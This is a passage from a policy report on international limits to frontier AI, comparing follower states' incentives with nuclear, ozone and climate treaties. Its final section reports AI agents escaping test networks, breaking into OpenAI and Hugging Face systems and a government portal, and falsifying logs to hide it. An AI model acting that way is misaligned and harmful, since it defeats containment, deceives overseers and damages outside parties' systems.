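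Whether a limit would freeze the gap between countries depends on its design. If every country faces the same ceiling on training, the leading states stop at the ceiling while the others can keep improving, so the gap between their models shrinks. A limit on buying chips would preserve the gap, because countries with few chips would stay that way. A licence that only existing frontier developers could obtain would also preserve it. The freeze argument is therefore much weaker against an equal ceiling on training than against limits on chips, though even under an equal ceiling the leading states would keep their data centres, companies and customers.

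Whether freezing the gap helps poorer countries also depends on how the gap would change without a limit. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues modelled the world economy in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) and found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it. If that is right, leaving AI unrestricted would widen the gap. A government in a poor country might still prefer this outcome, because its people could be better off in absolute terms even as they fell further behind.

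Countries that depend on foreign AI suppliers would also lose much of their choice under a rule against open-weight models. These models offer some independence, but the World Bank notes that running them at scale requires either chips controlled by major powers or a commercial cloud provider, often a foreign one. The share of notable new models that are open has also been falling since 2020. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, describes developing countries as caught between competing suppliers, with Chinese systems often cheaper but with fewer safeguards against use for surveillance.

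However, few countries can escape dependence by building everything themselves. The World Bank warns that national AI industries could become a trap, because chips, models and data centres are cheaper at large scale. Each country that builds its own raises costs for all of them, and small countries suffer most. The bank recommends using several suppliers and open models, and bargaining jointly with other countries. Most developing countries would therefore lose more from a ban on open-weight models, which already give them some independence, than from a ceiling on training, which would rule out an independence they were unlikely to achieve.

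### The case that powerful AI would harm the South most

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by a Canadian think tank, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that developing countries have more to fear from AI progress than richer ones. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024 they expected such systems in five to ten years.

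Their economic argument is that AI could weaken the appeal of cheap labour, which many developing countries have relied on to attract factories and office work from abroad. If AI can do the office work, companies in rich countries have less reason to send it overseas. If AI-controlled robots can then do the manual work, factories may leave too. Developing countries would lose export income, and the productivity gains would go mainly to the countries that own the AI.

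Evidence on current systems only partly supports this. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. Schindler and colleagues, using a different measure, put 13% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa at significant risk, compared with around 30% in Europe and the Americas. But the jobs at risk are often among the best available. The World Bank finds that in South Asia, generative AI has already cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

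These figures are also for generative AI, which mostly does mental work. Manual jobs protect developing countries for now, and Abungu and colleagues worry about what happens when that protection ends. The figures neither confirm nor refute their prediction for that later period.

The other main part of the argument is that courts, regulators and civil society groups are often too corrupt or too poorly funded to stop a government from using AI against its critics. Abungu and colleagues cite concerns about AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The World Bank reports that 73% of developing countries have data protection laws, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and that enforcement is rare.

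Armed conflict is also more common in the South, and Africa alone had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020. Sceptics say that armed groups there lack the computing power and expertise to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign backers can supply the weapons, as several governments allegedly did with drones in Sudan, and that prices will fall. They also expect AI to make manipulation of the public more effective and Western culture more dominant. Finally, they worry that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, which would threaten rich and poor countries alike.

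Most of these arguments support restraint by other countries. The Philippines has about 1.3 million workers in call centres and similar outsourced services, and limiting its own AI would not save their jobs if American clients automated the work. A country at war gains little by giving up AI weapons if foreign backers keep supplying them to its enemy.

Surveillance is different because a state could prevent the harm by limiting its own use of AI. But the government that would have to accept this limit benefits from watching its opponents. Citizens may therefore have a strong interest in restraint that their government, which decides whether to sign a treaty, does not share.

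### A worked example of the decision to join

A state joins an agreement if the risk it averts by joining, plus any inducement it receives and any penalty it avoids, is worth more than the benefit it gives up. Only the risk that depends on the state's own compliance counts, because if the leading states have already agreed to stop, the state benefits from that whether or not it signs.

The following example uses a hypothetical state with no frontier laboratory. All values are percentages of the income the state would have in ten years. AI is expected to add 4 percent, as in the IMF's high-adoption scenario for Sub-Saharan Africa, and the other numbers are invented. A catastrophe would destroy all of the state's income, so reducing the chance of one by a percentage point is worth 1 percent of that income. The example leaves out deaths, so it understates the value of restraint.

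A state behind the frontier considers two agreements. One caps training at a level far above anything the state could build. The other has the same cap but also limits chips and open-weight models, so the state loses half the gains it would have had from AI.

| | Training cap only | Cap plus limits on chips and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averted by the state's own compliance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
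| Inducement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty avoided | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total gain from joining | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Benefit given up | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Decision | Join | Refuse |

The training cap barely burdens the state, adding some paperwork and removing the remote option of building such a model later. It still would not sign without an inducement or a penalty, because 0.01 is less than 0.05, but a small payment or a mild threat would be enough to get it to sign. Under the wider agreement, the inducement would have to rise from 0.10 to more than 1.75.

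Suppose that restraint by the leading states cuts the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is worth 2 to this state, but the state loses 0.5 because better models arrive more slowly. It gains 1.5 from their restraint and would be right to call for it at the United Nations. On these numbers, it would also be right to refuse to join the wider agreement. If that agreement could take effect only with its signature, the state would do better to block it, because joining would leave it 0.35 worse off than having no agreement.

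Countries behind the frontier face a collective action problem like the one between the leading states, but each has a smaller effect on the risk. Each state that refuses restraint adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If 30 similar states refuse, they add 1.5 points and undo three-quarters of the reduction the leading states achieved.

The result depends on how much the state expects to gain from AI. A state that remains on the IMF's current path would gain only 0.4 from AI, so it would lose 0.2 under the wider agreement and would join. Countries with the best prospects for using AI are therefore the hardest to persuade. Joining would be in the state's interest even on the high-adoption path if the wider agreement spared it domestic harms, of the kind Abungu and colleagues describe, worth more than 1.65.

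Penalties may also be larger than the example assumes, and they need not appear in any treaty. The World Bank notes that a country that relies on a larger one for trade or security may follow its lead without any explicit threat. States with close ties to the European Union tended to be early to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms, while those closer to the United States were slower to support it or never did. A developing country's decision on AI limits could similarly depend less on its own view of the risk than on which leading state it needs more, especially if the two leading states disagree.

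### States that could host evasion

The claim that restraint by poor countries hardly matters is correct for most of them. Developing economies, presumably including China, have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a World Bank report quoted by Axios. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1%. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.4 gigawatts, under 1% of the world total, and Schindler and colleagues say this capacity mainly serves telecommunications and ordinary cloud computing. One of the region's larger projects would spread 12,000 AI chips across five African countries, a tiny fraction of China's stock.

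But a state can affect the risk without having a frontier laboratory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, identify several ways this could happen in countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil. A developer could train a dangerous model in such a country, either on a supercomputer or remotely through a cloud data centre. Local engineers could make an open-weight model more dangerous by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Some countries also supply many of the workers whose ratings teach models how to respond, so their rules on that work could influence models built elsewhere.

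Data centres matter most for a training cap. Lokshin's trade model showed that cheap electricity gives a country only a small advantage in producing compute, but a cap would create a new advantage for any country willing to ignore it. A company that could not legally train a model at home might pay far more than usual to train it in a country that allowed it. Only a few developing countries could offer this soon, because frontier training takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest candidate, given the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. India might follow, as might Malaysia, whose state of Johor is the fastest-growing data-centre hub in South-East Asia.

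Fine-tuning takes far less hardware than training a model from scratch, so many more countries could host it, and inspectors would find it harder to detect. An agreement that covered only large data centres would miss it, but restricting open-weight models to prevent it would impose the burden that makes developing countries refuse to join.

The illustration also covers a state that could host a forbidden training run. Suppose hosting would add 2 to its income and raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. By refusing, the state would avert a risk worth 1 to itself and keep the 0.30 from the inducement and the avoided penalty. Refusing is therefore worth 1.30, less than the 2 from hosting, so the state hosts. Every other country then faces the same extra percentage point of risk without the income. An additional inducement of just over 0.70, perhaps through benefit sharing,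 would change the state's decision. That would be a cheap way for the rest of the world to avoid the risk, provided it could check that the state kept its promise.

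## What past agreements between unequal states show

Governments have bargained like this before, over nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases. Each time, a few countries had far more of the technology than the rest, and negotiators had to decide whether to ask every country to accept the same limit. The results varied with what the stronger states gave up and what the weaker ones received in return.

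### The nuclear bargain

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, presented the plan in 1946. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals would see an AI agreement with a similar effect the same way.

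The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, openly divided states into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else get them. All other parties promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors verify their compliance.

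They received two promises in return, both in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help others develop it if they can, with attention to the needs of developing regions. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding opinion that states must also bring disarmament talks to a conclusion.

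Almost every state eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) counts 191 parties. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Historians disagree about how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany a reason not to acquire them.

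The nuclear powers have done less to keep their side of the bargain. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The total is far below the Cold War peak of around 70,000, but the cuts came mainly from deals between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

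The non-nuclear states could once put pressure on the nuclear powers because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally ran for only 25 years, after which a majority of parties could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 the parties made it permanent, so the nuclear powers no longer had to worry about renewal. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed text. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, finds that each one deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran, so anger over disarmament alone does not explain the failures.

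States without nuclear weapons also tried to act on their own. In 2017 they negotiated a treaty that bans the weapons outright. So far 95 states have signed it (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but no nuclear-armed state has. A ban on frontier AI that only follower states joined would have the same weakness.

Under the test in the first section, the NPT is mainly a limit on countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers, because those five could carry on much as before. The treaty is good evidence that most weaker states will accept an unequal limit, but not that leading states will limit themselves.

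### Why India refused

In 1965 India and other non-aligned countries proposed a different treaty, under which the nuclear powers would give up their arsenals and everyone else would agree not to build any. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, India was one of 21 countries that abstained. After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, the Government of India's *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy* restated its objection to "an arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have nots" and said the NPT's 1995 extension had left the weapons with five countries for good.

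This account is incomplete. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, examines Indian government papers from April 1968. They show that officials had already decided to refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its final draft reached the General Assembly. Negotiators were told to propose no amendments, in case an accepted one obliged India to sign, and to treat any improvement as inadequate. They were also told to play down the threat from China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, because describing it fully might have brought offers of protection that made refusal harder to justify. One senior negotiator privately conceded that disarmament was difficult to fit into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised India to keep arguing for its inclusion.

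India's complaint that the treaty was unfair was convenient, but the inequality was real. The treaty would have allowed China, India's main rival, to have nuclear weapons while denying them to India, because China had tested before the cut-off date and India had not. Better wording in Article VI would not have solved that problem.

The threat of penalties did not persuade India to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in 1968 that refusing might mean losing foreign aid. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main restriction. After holding out for forty years, India, a large country, had kept its weapons and gained access to much of the nuclear trade open to treaty members.

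India treated chemical weapons differently. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons for every member on the same terms, and it finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2009. The 1998 paper attributes this to India's preference for universal and non-discriminatory agreements. The comparison gives limited support to the idea that an ambitious follower state will accept an equal limit more easily than a permanent division, because chemical weapons mattered much less to India's security.

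### What inspectors could and could not do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and keep it from military use. It checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with the state's records and their own measurements. If the figures don't match, or the state refuses access, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself.

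For about twenty years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked mostly at the places that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those they were inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed. The agency already had legal authority to look for undeclared material but had seldom used it. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full inspection agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

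In 1992 and 1993, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration did not match their own findings and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, but many parties still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. Inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea.

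In 2002, an opposition group rather than the IAEA exposed hidden nuclear work in Iran. Sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 deal under which Iran limited its programme and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026.

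By June 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had gone a year without access to Iran's three most sensitive sites. The agency could not verify what had happened to 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement by four Western governments published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). One of the four, the United States, had bombed the sites and is not a neutral source, but the IAEA also said inspectors could not get in, in a confidential report described by ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Later that month the agency's chief said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026).

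Iran's experience could lead a follower state to doubt that limiting its AI development would bring lasting benefits or security. Iran accepted inspections, but the United States reimposed sanctions when its policy changed. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, has not been attacked as Iran has. Officials elsewhere may reasonably reply that Iran had broken the rules for years before 2015. Even so, a promise of benefits in return for restraint is worth little if the next government of a leading state can cancel it.

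### South Africa gives up its weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed.) South Africa had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered the programme closed. Technicians dismantled the weapons in secret. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and de Klerk told parliament about the programme only in March 1993.

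President F. W. de Klerk said South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because its security had improved. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. The government also wanted to escape its diplomatic isolation, and many observers suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to the Black majority government that was likely to succeed it. All of these reasons made the weapons less valuable to keep, and none involved a payment from another state.

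IAEA inspectors then had to check past activity, so they studied years of production records, visited former weapons sites and compared the uranium they found with what the plant could have made. They found no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, lists South Africa, Iraq and North Korea among the experiences that led to the Additional Protocol.

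South Africa's case shows that a state can give up a dangerous technology even after mastering it, and that openness afterwards can convince others it has done so. It is a weak precedent for the United States or China, though, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival nearby, earned no money from its bombs and had a government nearing the end of its rule. Its disarmament was also easier to verify, since inspectors could weigh its uranium, whereas a government that said it had deleted an AI model could have kept a copy on a few disks.

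### How the Montreal Protocol brought in developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. Industrialised countries had produced and used most of these chemicals. Developing countries used little but expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators, so the freeze argument in the previous section applied to these countries almost exactly.

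The Montreal Protocol first addressed the inequality between states by giving developing countries more time. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each reduction by ten years and increase their use in the meantime. Under the later, stricter schedule, industrialised countries stopped producing and importing CFCs by 1996, with small exceptions, and developing countries by 2010. Both groups had to meet the same final limits, so the unequal treatment had an end date, whereas the NPT sets no date for ending the inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons.

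China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol despite the delay offered to developing countries, because changing their factories would still cost money. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need a majority of each group. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars, a modest amount for an agreement that nearly every country has joined.

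The protocol also penalised countries that stayed outside it. Parties had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As membership grew, non-parties had fewer trading partners for these goods. The measures also discouraged companies from moving production to countries without limits. The threat of losing trade was believable because only a few producers made the chemicals, and most of them were in countries that joined early.

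Finke counts 197 ratifying states and finds that none has withdrawn. The parties have since ended nearly all production of the original chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Scientists were able to detect the emissions from air samples taken in other countries, without inspecting factories.

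The leading states' own interests explain much of the success. The United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, before any treaty existed. Its Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the country would benefit even if no other state joined. In terms of the game models, restraint was close to being the United States' best choice whatever other states did. The delay, the fund and the trade measures then brought in the other states. Similar measures might also bring other states into an AI agreement, but they did not make the leading states willing to go first on CFCs.

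### Climate: exemption, then self-chosen targets

Climate negotiators adopted the principle of different duties and applied it more strictly. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", because rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to act. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, which together were to cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets and no date for receiving any.

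The US Senate had already objected in July 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

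As with India and the NPT, the argument about fairness is hard to separate from the interest behind it. Senators who disliked the cost of cutting emissions had a good reason to emphasise China's exemption. But the exemption was also a real flaw, because China's emissions overtook America's around 2006, and a treaty that limited neither of the two largest emitters could not do much about the total. Canada, which had accepted a target, withdrew in 2011.

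The treatment of China is the part of this history most relevant to AI. The Montreal Protocol and Kyoto both classed it as a developing country. This was acceptable for ozone because the exemption would expire and the fund would pay for the change. In AI, China is a leading state, so an agreement that gave it a developing country's delay on frontier training limits would leave one of the main competitors unrestricted. The US Senate would almost certainly object, as it did to Kyoto.

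The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the fixed division between rich and poor countries. Every country must submit its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, but it faces no penalty for missing the target. Industrialised countries had also promised in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and they reached that goal two years late.

Nearly all countries joined the Paris Agreement because each could choose a target it was comfortable with. Finke counts 194 parties but notes that, by September 2025, fewer than a third had submitted the plans due that February. The United States has left twice. Partial emissions cuts still do some good, but a single developer that trains a dangerous AI model could harm everyone. An AI agreement that also let states choose their own targets might therefore attract many signatures and still fail if either leading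 state chose a weak one.

### Lessons from agreements on dual-use technology

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses, looking for lessons for AI. One is the IAEA's inspection system. The others differ in whom they bind and how members check on each other.

| Arrangement | What members accept | How they check | A serious failure |
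|---|---|---|---|
| START treaties | The United States and Russia limit their long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All members give up chemical weapons | Routine inspections, and others at short notice | Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
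| Biological Weapons Convention | All members give up biological weapons | Annual reports by the members themselves | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods | Exchanges of information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |

Wasil and colleagues emphasise verification most, and a comparison of the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions supports them. Both ban a whole class of weapon for everyone, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran from 1973 to 1991, and outsiders learned its scale only when two of its scientists defected. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the biological convention. It argued that cheats could still hide their work in undeclared laboratories, and it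 worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same concern about secrets if inspectors wanted access to their data centres.

Syria's case shows that inspectors can do little once a government decides to ignore them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the UN Security Council. Any AI agreement that referred violations to the council would face the same obstacle, since the United States and China also have vetoes.

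Two of the lessons directly concern unequal members. First, the organisations reserve some power for advanced countries and distribute the rest by region. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. This gives leading states a reason to stay and follower states some influence. Second, members share benefits, such as help with civilian nuclear energy or chemistry, to encourage countries to join. Wasil and colleagues describe these benefits but do not test whether they changed any government's decision. The Multilateral Fund provides better evidence, because China and India had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol before the fund was created and joined soon after.

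The START treaties are the closest of the five to a US–Chinese limit on AI, since both parties restricted themselves. They worked while each side could count the other's missiles and roughly match them. Two other treaties show what can happen when that balance changes. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after years of resentment at home about the lower ratio. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit current and future defences against long-range missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states and no longer regarded Russia as the same kind of rival.

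These precedents suggest that a trailing power may accept a lower limit for a while but is unlikely to accept it permanently. They also suggest that a leading power may leave an agreement when a technology it agreed not to build starts to look useful. An AI agreement would face both pressures, probably within a few years.

### Tracking chips like uranium

Many proposals for an AI inspection body (covered in a later section) rely on comparing advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make. The supply of leading chips is in some ways easier to monitor than the supply of uranium, because one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Inspectors can also count chips individually, whereas they can measure the powders, gases and liquids in nuclear plants only with some error.

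The comparison between chips and fissile material gets weaker once the chips leave the factory, because chips don't give off radiation that instruments can detect. A small theft of fissile material also matters more, because the IAEA's rough measure of what a first bomb requires is only 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips or more, so an inspector could overlook a few hundred without much risk. But existing controls miss far more than that. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for several such runs.

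Chips also become weaker evidence over time. A fixed amount of enriched uranium will always make about the same number of bombs of a given design, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year. An agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would eventually cover hardware that ordinary businesses own. Finke argues that a fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress without stopping it.

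The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily the finished product can be copied. Hatz reports that, according to one of the main studies of compute governance, the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with a bomb. Tracking chips can therefore help limit who trains the next frontier model, but it does far less to control models that already exist. According to a more optimistic study in Hatz's review, AI could be about as verifiable as nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and develop the verification methods in advance.

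### Whether AI has a substitute

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, the availability of alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. Scientific agreement about the danger of AI is only partial, since researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. Leading states could find the money to help poorer countries if they wanted an agreement enough.

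The difficult condition to meet for superintelligence is having a substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so consumers hardly noticed the change, and chemical companies such as DuPont could earn money from the replacements. No other product would give a government the military or economic lead it hopes to get from superintelligence, so a leading state that stopped developing it would have to forgo that lead.

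The comparison works better for most developing countries. For them, existing systems, such as the farming advice service in the previous section, are adequate substitutes for a frontier model that does not yet exist. A fund that paid for such systems could closely resemble the Multilateral Fund, but it would offer less to India or the United Arab Emirates, which want to build frontier models as well as use AI.

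### Separating civilian from dangerous uses

All of these bargains need a line between what a country may keep and what it must give up. The NPT's line has been less clear than Article IV implies. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and bombs typically use about 90%, but the same machines produce both. Iran has enriched uranium to 60% and insists its programme is civilian. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to IDSA, the negotiator who doubted the disarmament argument had privately called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable.

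Nuclear inspectors have a number they can measure. But an AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and no simple measurement separates the two uses. The amount of compute used in training indicates how capable a model is likely to be, but not what its owner will do with it. One study in Hatz's review, on the 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, concludes that arms control depends on being able to distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones. Governments could work on that distinction for AI now, for instance by separating data centres built for large training runs from those that only answer users' requests, although the same chips can often do both.

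AI negotiators therefore face a harder choice than nuclear negotiators did. A cap on frontier training alone would not stop some dangerous uses of existing models. Stopping those too would require the wider limits that developing countries have most reason to reject, and the agreement would start to resemble the nuclear bargain that India refused.

### Reasoning from a few chosen cases

The lessons drawn from past agreements depend on which agreements are studied. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) regards the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules, so it focuses on inspectors and enforcement. Writers who start from the Montreal Protocol focus on money and technology transfer. A sceptic could start from Kyoto and conclude that the US Senate will block any agreement that exempts a rival.

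Most studies also look only at agreements that governments concluded. All five arrangements that Wasil and colleagues examined, for example, came into force. Historians study the failed Baruch Plan because they find it interesting, but many other proposals failed so early that nobody studies them. Researchers can therefore learn from these studies how agreements break down, but very little about how often governments reach one.

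No one can know what would have happened without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that never wanted nuclear weapons gave up nothing by joining, so their compliance is not evidence that the treaty restrained them. Several of the explanations in this section also depend on events that negotiators could not arrange. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do before the NPT talks began, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two years before the Montreal Protocol was signed.

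*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier agreements as evidence that similar mechanisms are feasible, but adds that this does not guarantee success with AI. History better supports narrower claims about treaty design. Weaker states have accepted unequal duties when the inequality had an end date or came with money, and a few capable ones have refused when it looked permanent. Leading states have never agreed to stop developing a general-purpose technology that was already earning their companies billions of dollars.

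## What the United States and China have restricted

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the isolated network meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards. The models reached the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

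Agents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also escaped their test environments and entered outside systems without permission, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an Indian Express article by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Reddy blames poorly designed tests, which let increasingly capable agents do things they were not supposed to do.

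In September the heads of two of these companies spoke at the United Nations General Assembly. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would slow its development and repeated an earlier call for "pacing the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that the pursuit of AI's benefits was creating excessive risks. Both asked for international cooperation, which President Trump rejected in his speech to the Assembly. These companies would lose more than almost anyone from a limit on frontier training, so their support should have made one easier to adopt, but neither the United States nor China adopted one. The two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, and the United States tightened its limits on what China can buy or rent.

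### What Washington asks of its own developers

The Trump administration had rejected international rules before the July incidents. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from benefiting from AI.

Trump's tone changed during the autumn. In September he wanted to leave AI development largely alone and rely on the Justice Department to rein in companies if necessary, according to Reddy. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day and added that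 "whoever wins SI wins". (The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.) But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. When NBC asked what minimal safeguards would involve, Trump replied that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. These statements are consistent if Trump accepts safety rules that cost little and opposes any that would slow American companies.

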